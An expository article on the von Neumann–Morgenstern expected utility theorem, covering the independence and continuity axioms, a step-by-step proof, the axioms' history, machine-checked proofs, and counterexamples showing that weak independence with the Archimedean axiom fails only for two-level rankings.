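# The independence and continuity axioms for lotteries, and what a uniquely worst outcome shows about them

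## What are lotteries, and what do the axioms say about them?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know what their choices will lead to. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. If a person's preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, then we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced the theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and first printed a proof in the second edition (1947). Economists and philosophers have since used it both to describe how people choose under risk and to argue about which choices are rational.

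Two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity, together require that the person can rank all lotteries in a single order. The other two, independence and continuity, concern what happens to that order when one mixes lotteries. Each of these two comes in several versions that look interchangeable but differ in strength. The differences are easiest to see in rankings where one outcome is worse than everything else.

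### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is whatever may result from a choice, described fully enough to include everything the person cares about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50 percent chance of $100, a 20 percent chance of $200 and a 30 percent chance of $300. The outcomes need not be sums of money, but the probabilities must be known, as they are for the buyer of one raffle ticket among 10,000. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, contrasts such decisions "under risk" with decisions "under uncertainty", where the chooser has only a personal degree of belief, for instance about whether an operation will succeed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to risk, and the statistician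 Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to uncertainty in 1954.

The simplest interesting case has three outcomes, w (the worst), m (the middling one) and b (the best). A degenerate lottery, such as "m for certain", gives one outcome with probability 1. Because degenerate lotteries are lotteries, any ranking of lotteries includes a ranking of the outcomes.

Lotteries can also serve as prizes in other lotteries. For two lotteries p and r and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)r gives lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. Suppose that p gives b or w with probability 0.5 each, that r gives b with probability 0.2 and m with probability 0.8, and that α is 0.4. Multiplying along each path and adding up yields the final probabilities:

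- b: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32
- m: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- w: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.20

The theory treats the two-stage gamble and the single draw with these three probabilities as the same lottery. This is a substantive assumption, since a gambler who enjoys the suspense of a second draw might care about the difference. Some textbooks, including Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, list it as a separate axiom called Reduction. Most authors build it into the definition of a mixture, as above.

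### The preference relation

The notation p ≿ q means that a person regards lottery p as at least as good as lottery q. Lottery p is better than q, written p ≻ q, when p ≿ q but not q ≿ p. The two are equally good, written p ∼ q, when both p ≿ q and q ≿ p. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, starts from "better" instead and counts two lotteries as equally good when neither is better. The two approaches agree as long as the person can compare every pair of lotteries.

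Completeness requires that the person can compare every pair of lotteries: for all lotteries p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p, or both. Someone torn between becoming a cellist and becoming a surgeon may have incomplete preferences. They may find neither career better, and still find neither better when the surgeon's salary is raised slightly. If they had found the careers exactly equally good, the raise would have made them prefer surgery.

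Transitivity is the condition that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea violates it. If both axioms hold, a person's preferences rank all lotteries in a single order from worst to best, with ties allowed. But neither axiom connects a mixture's rank to the ranks of the lotteries that make it up.

### Independence and continuity

Independence supplies a connection. In its two-way form it is the following condition, for all lotteries p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1:

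p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r.

Under two-way independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same weight, never changes how the two compare. Suppose Anna and a friend will toss a coin to settle their evening. On tails they cook at home. On heads they go to a restaurant, which Anna must name before the toss. Under the axiom, she is at least as happy to name the Thai restaurant as the Italian one if and only if she likes the Thai restaurant at least as much. The weight α cannot be 0, because both mixtures would then be r, and we could learn nothing about p and q by comparing them.

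Fishburn presents the usual defence of the axiom in terms of the two stages. Both mixtures lead to r with probability 1−α, and in that event the person is equally well off whichever mixture she chose. Her preference between the mixtures should therefore depend only on the remaining event, in which one mixture gives her p and the other gives her q.

Continuity, in the form of the Archimedean axiom, limits how much better or worse one lottery can be than another. If p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

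αp + (1−α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.

So if q lies strictly between p and r, a mixture of p and r with enough p is better than q, and one with enough r is worse. Suppose someone prefers a picnic in the sun (p) to lunch at home (q), and lunch at home to a picnic in a thunderstorm (r). Their preferences satisfy the axiom if they still prefer the picnic to lunch at home when the risk of a storm is small enough, and prefer lunch at home when the risk is high enough. Fishburn sees some common sense in the axiom but regards it more as a concession to the real numbers than as part of an intuitive idea of rationality. Without it, some lotteries could be infinitely better than others, and real numbers could not represent the ranking.

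### Expected utility and the theorem

A utility function u assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, with each one weighted by the probability of its outcome:

EU(p) = p(x₁)u(x₁) + p(x₂)u(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)u(xₙ).

Moscati gives the example of a man deciding whether to buy a five-euro ticket in a raffle with 10,000 tickets. The prize is a holiday in Greece, which has utility 60,000 for him, and losing the five euros has utility −7. The expected utility of buying is 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If keeping the money has utility 0, then under expected utility theory he should not buy the ticket.

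The theorem can now be put exactly. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, two-way independence and the Archimedean axiom if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q).

It is easy to show that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. A mixture that gives p probability α and r probability 1−α has expected utility α·EU(p) + (1−α)·EU(r). When we compare it with the same mixture of q and r, the r terms cancel and only the comparison of p with q remains, so independence holds. The other three axioms follow from familiar properties of numbers. It is harder to prove the converse, that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected utility of some function u. The proof constructs u by comparing each outcome with mixtures of the best and worst outcomes.

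The function u is unique up to the choice of scale and zero point. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, never changes how two lotteries compare, and only changes of this kind are guaranteed to preserve every comparison. Suppose w, m and b have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. An even chance of b or w has expected utility 0.5, so m for certain is better. Rescaling the utilities to 10, 40 and 60 gives the even chance 35 and m 40, so m is still better. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the three outcomes in order but puts the even chance, still at 0.5, above m. Utilities can't show that one outcome is twice as good as another, because moving the zero point changes their ratio. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on every permitted scale. Here m always lies 60 percent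 of the way from w to b, which means that m for certain is exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of b with w otherwise.

The theorem establishes that a suitable u exists, but it doesn't imply that the person calculates anything. Her preferences may come from habit, deliberation or a gut feeling. The function u also need not measure how strongly she desires each outcome. Fishburn illustrates this with the sum of money whose utility lies halfway between those of $0 and $100. On an older conception of utility, this is the sum x for which her preference for $100 over x is as strong as her preference for x over $0. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the sum she finds as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The two sums may differ, and only the second bears on the theorem. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether u corresponds to anything in the mind. Moscati thinks expected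 utility theory is best understood as an "as-if" model, in which people choose as though they maximised the expectation of u.

### How independence became an explicit axiom

Valuing gambles by averaging is much older than the axioms. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens considered a game in which a player picks one of two closed hands, one holding three shillings and the other seven, and valued it at the average, five shillings. By 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli had noticed that some games have an infinite average payoff although no sensible person would pay much to play them. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should instead average the subjective value of their wealth, which grows more slowly as wealth increases. This was expected utility, but Bernoulli assumed the averaging, which von Neumann and Morgenstern later derived from conditions on preference.

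Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms, which caused much confusion for several years. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain why the mathematics was nevertheless correct. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed what they called utilities, which in modern terms are classes of equally good lotteries. The mixture of two classes is well defined only if it does not matter which member one takes from each. So if p and p′ are equally good, mixing p with r must give a result as good as mixing p′ with r at the same weight. This condition is a form of independence, implicit in the notation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing to adding masses, where replacing an object with another of equal mass does not change the total. This is a well-confirmed physical fact about masses, but Fishburn and Wakker point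 out that independence is not similarly well confirmed for preferences.

The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements of the condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Neither claimed to have discovered it. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), who collected participants' letters and recollections, think it plausible that Nash arrived at it on his own, while Marschak's paper grew out of exchanges at the Cowles Commission, an American economic research institute. Norman Dalkey had worked out in 1949 how von Neumann and Morgenstern had relied on the condition without stating it, but few people noticed. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud published this explanation in 1952.

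Paul Samuelson, whose name later became attached to the axiom, was at first a severe critic of expected utility, as Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. In letters of 1950, Samuelson convinced Savage that the theorem needs the full independence axiom. Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed in 1948 that it was enough for a mixture of two lotteries always to lie between them in preference. Savage persuaded Samuelson that the axiom was reasonable. Samuelson was most convinced by the fact that the prizes of a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but nobody receives two prizes from one draw, so one prize cannot complement another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made the same observation in passing.

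The axioms have no single standard form. Fishburn uses Niels Erik Jensen's 1967 version of independence, which applies only when one lottery is strictly better than the other, and combines it with the Archimedean axiom. I. N. Herstein and John Milnor (1953) required independence only for equally good lotteries and even-chance mixtures, and made up for this with a stronger continuity axiom. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, finds similar variety in modern textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs two-way independence with a continuity axiom under which some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states independence in one direction only: if p is at least as good as q, the mixture with p is at least as good as the mixture with q. These versions are not equivalent,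 so one cannot freely combine the independence axiom of one book with the continuity axiom of another. For example, some rankings with a single worst outcome satisfy both one-directional independence and the Archimedean axiom, but no utility function can represent them.

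## Why do independence and continuity together give expected utility?

The Archimedean axiom does lead to expected utility if we combine it with strict independence. This is the condition that if p ≻ q, then

αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r

for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Together with completeness and transitivity, these are Jensen's axioms, which the economist David Kreps also uses in his textbook *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988). The proof below is for finitely many outcomes.

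We can compare every outcome with gambles between the best outcome, b, and the worst, w. Suppose someone finds an outcome m exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of b and a 40 percent chance of w. We can then replace m with that gamble wherever m occurs in a lottery. When we have done this for every outcome, each lottery has become a gamble between b and w, and the person prefers whichever gives the higher chance of b. Most of the proof consists of showing that such a gamble exists for every outcome and that the person finds each lottery as good after the replacements as before.

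Because there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. Assume for now that b ≻ w. Let G(α) be the gamble that gives b with probability α and w otherwise.

### Step 1: A higher chance of b is strictly better

If α > β, then G(α) ≻ G(β). This follows from strict independence alone.

We first consider the case where β is 0, so G(β) is w. If α is 1, the claim is that b ≻ w. If α is less than 1, G(α) is a mixture of b and w, and we can treat w as a mixture of w with itself at the same weight. The two mixtures differ only in that one contains b where the other contains w. Since b ≻ w, strict independence gives G(α) ≻ w.

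Now let β be greater than 0. G(β) is a mixture of G(α) and w, with weight β/α on G(α). For example, a 25 percent chance of playing G(0.8), with w otherwise, gives b with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so it is the same lottery as G(0.2). G(0.8) is also a mixture of G(0.8) with itself at the same weight. The two mixtures differ only in the 75 percent part, where one has G(0.8) and the other has w. Since G(0.8) ≻ w, strict independence gives G(0.8) ≻ G(0.2). The same argument works for any α > β > 0.

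Weak independence, which only carries "at least as good" over to mixtures, would not be enough here. It allows the any-chance ranking, on which only getting w for certain is bad and a 1 percent chance of b is as good as getting b for certain.

### Step 2: Each outcome matches exactly one gamble

For every outcome x, there is exactly one number u(x) between 0 and 1 such that x ∼ G(u(x)), and this number will be the utility of x. It is 1 for b and any outcome as good as b, and 0 for w and any outcome as bad as w. That leaves outcomes strictly between w and b, such as m.

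As α rises from 0 to 1, G(α) keeps getting better, by Step 1. It starts out worse than m and ends up better than m. Let t be the point where it becomes better, so that G(α) is better than m at every α above t and at no α below t. The Archimedean axiom implies that G(t) and m are equally good, because it rules out both alternatives:

- Suppose G(t) ≻ m. Since m ≻ w, the axiom gives us a mixture of G(t) and w that is still better than m. But this mixture has a chance of b below t, where no gamble is better than m.
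- Suppose m ≻ G(t). Since b ≻ m, the axiom gives us a mixture of b and G(t) that is still worse than m. But this mixture has a chance of b above t, where every gamble is better than m.

By completeness, the only remaining possibility is m ∼ G(t). No other gamble can match m, since by Step 1 any other gamble is strictly better or strictly worse than G(t).

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, illustrates this with three vacations. Someone prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village. If they find Rome exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of Paris with the village otherwise, then Rome has utility 0.7. One could find this number by offering them a series of gambles. If they choose Rome over a 60 percent chance of Paris, but an 80 percent chance of Paris over Rome, then Rome's utility lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and further choices can narrow the range.

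Steps 1 and 2 do not depend on b and w being single outcomes, so whenever p ≻ q ≻ r, exactly one mixture of p and r is as good as q.

### Step 3: Equally good lotteries are interchangeable in mixtures

Next, we replace each outcome with its matching gamble. This requires indifference independence: if p ∼ q, then αp + (1−α)r ∼ αq + (1−α)r. Strict independence does not give us this directly, because it applies only when one lottery is better than the other. Herstein and Milnor assumed a version of indifference independence, but here we can derive it.

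Suppose p ∼ q, but their mixtures with r are not equally good. Let P = αp + (1−α)r and Q = αq + (1−α)r, with p and q labeled so that P ≻ Q.

First suppose that some lottery s is better than p, and so also better than q. We improve q slightly by mixing in a little of s:

q′ = εs + (1−ε)q, where ε is strictly between 0 and 1.

Strict independence implies that q′ ≻ q, and since p and q are equally good, q′ ≻ p. Strict independence then implies that αq′ + (1−α)r is better than P. This holds for every ε, so even the slightest improvement to q lifts its mixture with r from below P to above P.

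The Archimedean axiom forbids such a jump. Let S be the mixture αs + (1−α)r. Strict independence gives S ≻ P, so S ≻ P ≻ Q. According to the Archimedean axiom, there is then some ε for which

P ≻ εS + (1−ε)Q.

But multiplying out the probabilities shows that εS + (1−ε)Q is the same lottery as αq′ + (1−α)r, which we just found to be better than P. This is a contradiction.

If no lottery is better than p, but some lottery s is worse, we make p slightly worse instead. Let p′ = εs + (1−ε)p. Then q ≻ p′, so Q is better than αp′ + (1−α)r for every ε. But P ≻ Q ≻ S, so by the Archimedean axiom some mixture of P and S is better than Q. Every such mixture has the form αp′ + (1−α)r, so this is again a contradiction. If no lottery is better or worse than p, all lotteries are equally good, including P and Q, which contradicts P ≻ Q.

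This step requires the Archimedean axiom. Suppose someone finds b and m equally good and prefers whichever lottery has the smaller chance of w. If two lotteries have the same nonzero chance of w, this person prefers the one with the higher chance of b. If neither lottery has any chance of w, the person is indifferent. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and strict independence. But b ∼ m, and an even chance of b or w is better than an even chance of m or w. The Archimedean axiom fails because adding any further chance of w to the better of these two gambles makes it worse than the other.

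Fishburn derives indifference independence in another way, using r itself as the inferior lottery. Suppose p and q are both better than r, and suppose this time that Q ≻ P. Since Q ≻ P ≻ r, some mixture of Q and r, with weight a on Q, is exactly as good as P. We can also get this mixture by combining aq + (1−a)r with r at the original weight α. But aq + (1−a)r is worse than q, and therefore worse than p. By strict independence, its mixture with r must then be worse than P, which contradicts the choice of a.

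### Step 4: Substitute and add up

We can replace each outcome x of any lottery p with the matching gamble G(u(x)), one outcome at a time. By indifference independence, each replacement leaves the lottery exactly as good as before, so by transitivity the final lottery is as good as p. Its only outcomes are b and w. Outcome x had probability p(x), and its replacement leads to b with probability u(x), so the total chance of b is the sum of the products p(x)u(x), which is the expected utility of p. So p ∼ G(EU(p)), and likewise q ∼ G(EU(q)) for any lottery q. By Step 1, the gamble with the higher chance of b is better, so p ≿ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q).

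We assumed at the start that b ≻ w. If b ∼ w instead, all outcomes are equally good. We can then replace every outcome in every lottery with b, so all lotteries are equally good too, and a constant utility function represents the person's preferences.

For an example, suppose that m matches a 0.6 chance of b, and compare these two lotteries:

- The first gives m with probability 0.5 and w with probability 0.5. Replacing m turns it into a gamble with a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 chance of b.
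- The second gives b with probability 0.25, m with probability 0.10 and w with probability 0.65. Replacing m turns it into a gamble with a 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.31 chance of b.

The second lottery is better, although it is more likely to end in w. The comparison is close and depends on how good m is. If m had matched a 0.7 chance of b, the first lottery would have been better, with a value of 0.35 against 0.32. The two are equally good when m matches a 0.625 chance of b.

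The same construction shows why utilities are unique up to scale and zero point. Let v be any other utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries correctly. Since x and G(u(x)) are equally good, v(x) must equal the expected value of v for that gamble:

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1−u(x))v(w) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)]u(x).

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one to measure against. In his proof, Fishburn therefore chooses any two lotteries, one better than the other, gives them utilities 1 and 0, and compares the remaining lotteries with these two. Suppose we give m utility 1 and w utility 0. Outcome b lies outside this range, but we know that m is as good as a 0.6 chance of b with w otherwise. So 1 = 0.6 × u(b), and u(b) is about 1.67. If we instead give b utility 1 and m utility 0, the same indifference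 puts w at −1.5. Fishburn shows that a single scale built this way works for all lotteries.

### The probability triangle

With three outcomes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a plane. The horizontal axis is the probability of w, the vertical axis is the probability of b, and m has the remaining probability. The lotteries fill a right-angled triangle, and economists call it the Marschak–Machina triangle. Getting m for certain is at the origin, w for certain is at the right-hand corner, and b for certain is at the top. The gambles between b and w lie along the sloping side.

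An indifference curve is a set of points that represent equally good lotteries. When m has utility 0.6, the expected utility of a lottery is

0.6 + 0.4 × (probability of b) − 0.6 × (probability of w).

Setting this equal to a constant gives a straight line. Each line runs from one of the two perpendicular sides to the sloping side, as in these three cases:

| Expected utility | Lottery where the line starts | Lottery where it meets the sloping side |
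|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 m, 0.5 w | 0.30 b, 0.70 w |
| 0.60 | m for certain | 0.60 b, 0.40 w |
| 0.80 | 0.5 b, 0.5 m | 0.80 b, 0.20 w |

All three lines have a slope of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the chance of w rises by one percentage point, the chance of b must rise by 1.5 points to keep the person indifferent, with both increases taken from the chance of m. If m had utility 0.9, the lines would have a slope of 9, and it would take nine points of b to make up for one point of w. The person prefers lotteries on lines further up and to the left.

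Indifference independence implies that the indifference curves are straight. If p and q are equally good, then mixing each with q in the same proportions gives equally good lotteries, so αp + (1−α)q is as good as q. These mixtures make up the straight line between p and q, so every point on that line is equally good.

Mixing p and q with a third lottery r moves both points the same fraction of the way towards r. The line segment between them becomes shorter but keeps its direction, and by independence its endpoints are still equally good. By choosing r and the mixing weight α suitably, we can place such a segment through any point inside the triangle, so the indifference curves are parallel.

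### Machine-checked proofs

Researchers have also verified the theorem with proof assistants, which are computer programs that check every inference in a proof. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, use one called Isabelle, and Li uses one called Lean. Both assume completeness, transitivity and a finite, non-empty set of outcomes. Their other axioms differ from each other and from Jensen's:

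| | Proof above | Isabelle proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: for all p, q, r and … | all α with 0 < α < 1 | all α with 0 < α ≤ 1 | all α with 0 < α ≤ 1 |
| … it holds that | if p ≻ q, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r | p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r | if p ≻ q, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r; if p ∼ q, the mixtures are equally good |
| Continuity: for all p, q, r with … | p ≻ q ≻ r | p ≿ q ≿ r | p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r |
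| … there exist | α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r | an α from 0 to 1, endpoints allowed, with αp + (1−α)r ∼ q | α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r |

Allowing α to equal 1 in the independence axiom makes no difference, since the mixtures are then just p and q.

Parsert and Kaliszyk assume more than Jensen does. Their continuity axiom is solvability, which directly gives the matching gambles of Step 2, just as two-way independence gives the indifference independence of Step 3. They note that continuity is "sometimes called Archimedean Axiom", but Jensen's Archimedean axiom does not involve equally good lotteries. They also prove the converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies their axioms. Some of their lemmas cover points that a written proof would pass over, such as that indifference independence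 still holds when r is the first lottery in the mixture rather than the second.

Li assumes both strict independence and indifference independence, but the continuity axiom as printed is too strong. It applies whenever p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, including when q is p itself, and then it requires some mixture of p and r to be better than p. But strict independence implies that p is better than every such mixture, as Li also proves. So the axioms hold only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries. The vacation example violates them, because no gamble between Paris and the remote village is better than Paris for certain.

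The theorem still holds for these axioms, since a constant utility function represents complete indifference, but it covers only this trivial case. A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms without confirming that the axioms fit the preferences their author had in mind. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r fixes the problem by turning the condition into the Archimedean axiom. Outcomes exactly as good as b or w then need separate treatment, as in Step 2.

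## What goes wrong if independence runs in only one direction?

The proof above uses strict independence from its first step. Some authors assume only weak independence, the condition that if p ≿ q, then

αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r

for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Ozbek names this version after Samuelson. It is one half of two-way independence, since it takes us from the lotteries to their mixtures but not back again. Mixing can then never reverse a preference, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie. This is enough to break the theorem.

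### The any-chance ranking

Suppose there are only two outcomes, b and w. On the any-chance ranking, all lotteries with some chance of b are equally good, and w for certain is worse. Someone might rank entries in a raffle this way if they only wanted something to hope for. One ticket out of 10,000 would be as good for them as all 10,000, and having no ticket would be worse.

To check the axioms, we give a lottery the score 1 if it has any chance of b, and 0 if it is w for certain. A mixture of p and r has some chance of b whenever p or r has, so its score is the higher of the two scores:

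score of αp + (1−α)r = max(score of p, score of r).

Most of the axioms hold:

- **Completeness and transitivity:** The person ranks lotteries by a number, and any two numbers are comparable.
- **Weak independence:** If p scores at least as high as q, then the maximum of p's score and r's score is at least the maximum of q's score and r's score.
- **Indifference independence:** If p and q have the same score, so do their mixtures with r.
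- **Solvability:** There are only two levels, so a lottery q that lies between p and r in preference is exactly as good as one of them. That lottery is itself a mixture of p and r, with weight 1 or 0.
- **The Archimedean axiom:** This axiom applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r. With two levels there are no such lotteries, so nothing can violate it.

Strict independence fails. We know that b ≻ w, but mixing each half-and-half with b gives b for certain and an even chance of b or w. Both have score 1, so they are equally good.

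Mixture continuity also fails. It requires the set of weights α at which αb + (1−α)w is at least as good as b to be closed. This set contains every weight above 0 but not 0 itself, where the mixture is w. It is not closed, because the weights 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on all belong to it and approach 0. The lottery stays exactly as good as b however small the chance of b becomes, and is worse only when that chance is 0.

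Ozbek proves that mixture continuity implies both solvability and the Archimedean axiom. The any-chance ranking shows that those two axioms together do not imply mixture continuity, even when weak independence also holds.

No utility function can represent this ranking by expected utility. Since the even chance is as good as b, we would need

0.5u(b) + 0.5u(w) = u(b),

which implies u(w) = u(b). But then w would be as good as b. The scores 1 and 0 do put the lotteries in the right order, but they are not expected utilities. The even chance has score 1, while the average of the scores of b and w is 0.5.

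The any-chance ranking can turn a strict preference into a tie only when we mix in something good. Ozbek calls a ranking scale independent if mixing each of two lotteries with the worst outcome preserves both strict preferences and ties. The any-chance ranking has this property because a lottery with some chance of b still has some chance of b after we mix it with w. But it violates another part of independence, betweenness, which requires that if p ≻ q, every mixture of the two is worse than p and better than q. Here b ≻ w, but every mixture of them is as good as b.

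### The missing direction is strict independence

The half of two-way independence that we left out is the following condition:

if αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r, then p ≿ q.

Equivalently, if p is not at least as good as q, then the mixture with p is not at least as good as the mixture with q. For someone with complete preferences, "p is not at least as good as q" means that q ≻ p. So the condition becomes that if q ≻ p, then αq + (1−α)r ≻ αp + (1−α)r, which is strict independence with p and q exchanged.

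Ozbek notes that, under completeness, weak independence is equivalent to the condition that if αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r, then p ≻ q. This is the converse of strict independence. Someone who satisfies it and strictly prefers the mixture with p to the mixture with q must also strictly prefer p to q, but they can strictly prefer p to q without strictly preferring the mixture with p.

### The any-risk ranking

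There are also rankings on which one lottery is better than another, but the two become equally good when we mix each with something bad. On the any-risk ranking, every lottery with some chance of w is as bad as w, and all others are equally good. If b and w are the only outcomes, b for certain is better than every other lottery, and a 99.9 percent chance of b is no better than w for certain.

Give a lottery the score 0 if it has any chance of w, and 1 otherwise. A mixture has some chance of w whenever either of its parts does, so its score is the minimum of their scores. The same axioms hold as before, by the same checks with "minimum" in place of "maximum". Strict independence fails because b is better than w, but an even chance of b or w is exactly as bad as w. Mixture continuity also fails, because the set of weights α at which αb + (1−α)w is at most as good as w is [0, 1), which is not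 closed.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, use the any-risk ranking to distinguish weak from two-way independence. They combine weak independence with a continuity axiom that Robert Aumann introduced in 1962: if αp + (1−α)q ≻ r for every α above 0, then q ≿ r. This axiom is equivalent to mixture continuity under two-way independence but not under weak independence, because the any-risk ranking satisfies Aumann's axiom and violates mixture continuity.

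The any-chance ranking also satisfies Aumann's axiom. Since w is the only lottery that is worse than any other, r would have to be w, and every lottery is at least as good as w.

### More than two outcomes

Both rankings work with any number of outcomes. If we add a middling outcome m, the any-chance ranking makes m exactly as good as b. Every point in the probability triangle is then equally good, except the corner at w, which is bad. On the any-risk ranking, the lotteries on the side between m and b are good, and every other point is as bad as w.

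More generally, we can divide the outcomes into good and bad ones however we like, and call a lottery good either if it has any chance of a good outcome or only if it has no chance of a bad one. A mixture is again as good as its better part under the first rule and as good as its worse part under the second, so every such ranking satisfies weak independence and the Archimedean axiom.

### Every possible ranking with two outcomes

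With two outcomes, we can list all the rankings that satisfy completeness, transitivity and weak independence. As in the proof of the theorem, let G(α) be the gamble that gives b with probability α and w otherwise. The possible rankings depend on whether any two different gambles are equally good, because a single tie makes almost all the gambles equally good.

Suppose, for example, that G(0.5) ∼ G(1). Weak independence applies in both directions when two lotteries are equally good, so their mixtures with any third gamble are equally good too. If we give the third gamble, G(r), weight 0.8, we get

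G(0.1 + 0.8r) ∼ G(0.2 + 0.8r).

As r goes from 0 to 1, the number on the left goes from 0.1 to 0.9. So G(0.2) ∼ G(0.3), G(0.3) ∼ G(0.4), and so on. By transitivity, G(0.2) is as good as G(0.9).

The same method works for any tie G(x) ∼ G(y), with x < y. If we mix each gamble with G(r), giving the original gamble weight α, we get two equally good gambles whose chances of b differ by α(y−x). A smaller α makes this step shorter and lets us place it closer to 0 or 1. To connect two chances s and t strictly between 0 and 1, we choose a step that divides the distance between them evenly and is short enough to place anywhere between them. All non-degenerate gambles are therefore equally good.

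This leaves the two degenerate lotteries, b and w. Assume b ≿ w, since otherwise we can swap their names. Mixing both with b shows that b ≿ G(0.5), and mixing both with w shows that G(0.5) ≿ w. Each of these comparisons may be strict or a tie, which gives four possible rankings.

If no two different gambles are equally good, the person must rank gambles by their chance of b, which is expected utility with u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. Step 1 of the proof, with "at least as good" in place of "better", shows that a higher chance of b is at least as good as a lower one. Since there are no ties, it must be better.

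All five rankings satisfy weak independence, but they differ on the other axioms:

| Ranking | Strict independence | Archimedean axiom | Solvability | Mixture continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility: a higher chance of b is better | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Total indifference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any-chance: b ∼ G(0.5) ≻ w | no | yes | yes | no |
| Any-risk: b ≻ G(0.5) ∼ w | no | yes | yes | no |
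| Three levels: b ≻ G(0.5) ≻ w, with all non-degenerate gambles tied | no | no | yes | no |

The Archimedean axiom rules out the three-level ranking. Since b ≻ G(0.5) ≻ w, the axiom requires some mixture of b and w to be better than G(0.5), but every non-degenerate mixture is exactly as good as G(0.5). With two outcomes, weak independence and the Archimedean axiom therefore leave only expected utility, total indifference, the any-chance ranking and the any-risk ranking. Only the last two are exceptions to the theorem.

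Bauch (2024), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, uses a stronger independence axiom, under which a tie between two lotteries extends to every lottery on the straight line through them. With two outcomes, this line contains all the lotteries, including b and w, so a single tie between different lotteries means total indifference. Under weak independence, a tie between lotteries extends to their mixtures, but a tie between mixtures need not extend back to the original lotteries. The tie may therefore stop just before b or w, as it does in the two counterexamples.

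### A middle level restores the theorem

For any finite number of outcomes, weak independence and the Archimedean axiom can fail to give expected utility only if the ranking has exactly two levels.

Let b be a best outcome and w a worst one. By weak independence, every lottery lies between them in preference. Suppose some lottery q lies strictly between them, so b ≻ q ≻ w. The Archimedean axiom gives a mixture of b and w that is better than q and another that is worse, so these two mixtures are not equally good. But if any two different mixtures of b and w were equally good, all the non-degenerate ones would be equally good, including these two. So no two different mixtures of b and w are equally good, and a higher chance of b is always strictly better.

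Step 1 of the proof needed strict independence to establish this. Step 3 now follows immediately, because weak independence implies indifference independence. The remaining steps are unchanged, so the person maximises expected utility.

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Greece to a weekend at home, and a weekend at home to a weekend in hospital. If they satisfy weak independence and the Archimedean axiom, they must rank some gamble between Greece and the hospital above staying at home, and another such gamble below it.

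This result also bears on a conjecture of Ozbek's. One of his theorems combines parts of independence with a continuity axiom weaker than solvability. He suspects that weak independence could replace those parts only if one assumed a topological continuity axiom, which, like mixture continuity, requires certain sets to be closed. His framework includes at least one outcome strictly between the best and the worst.

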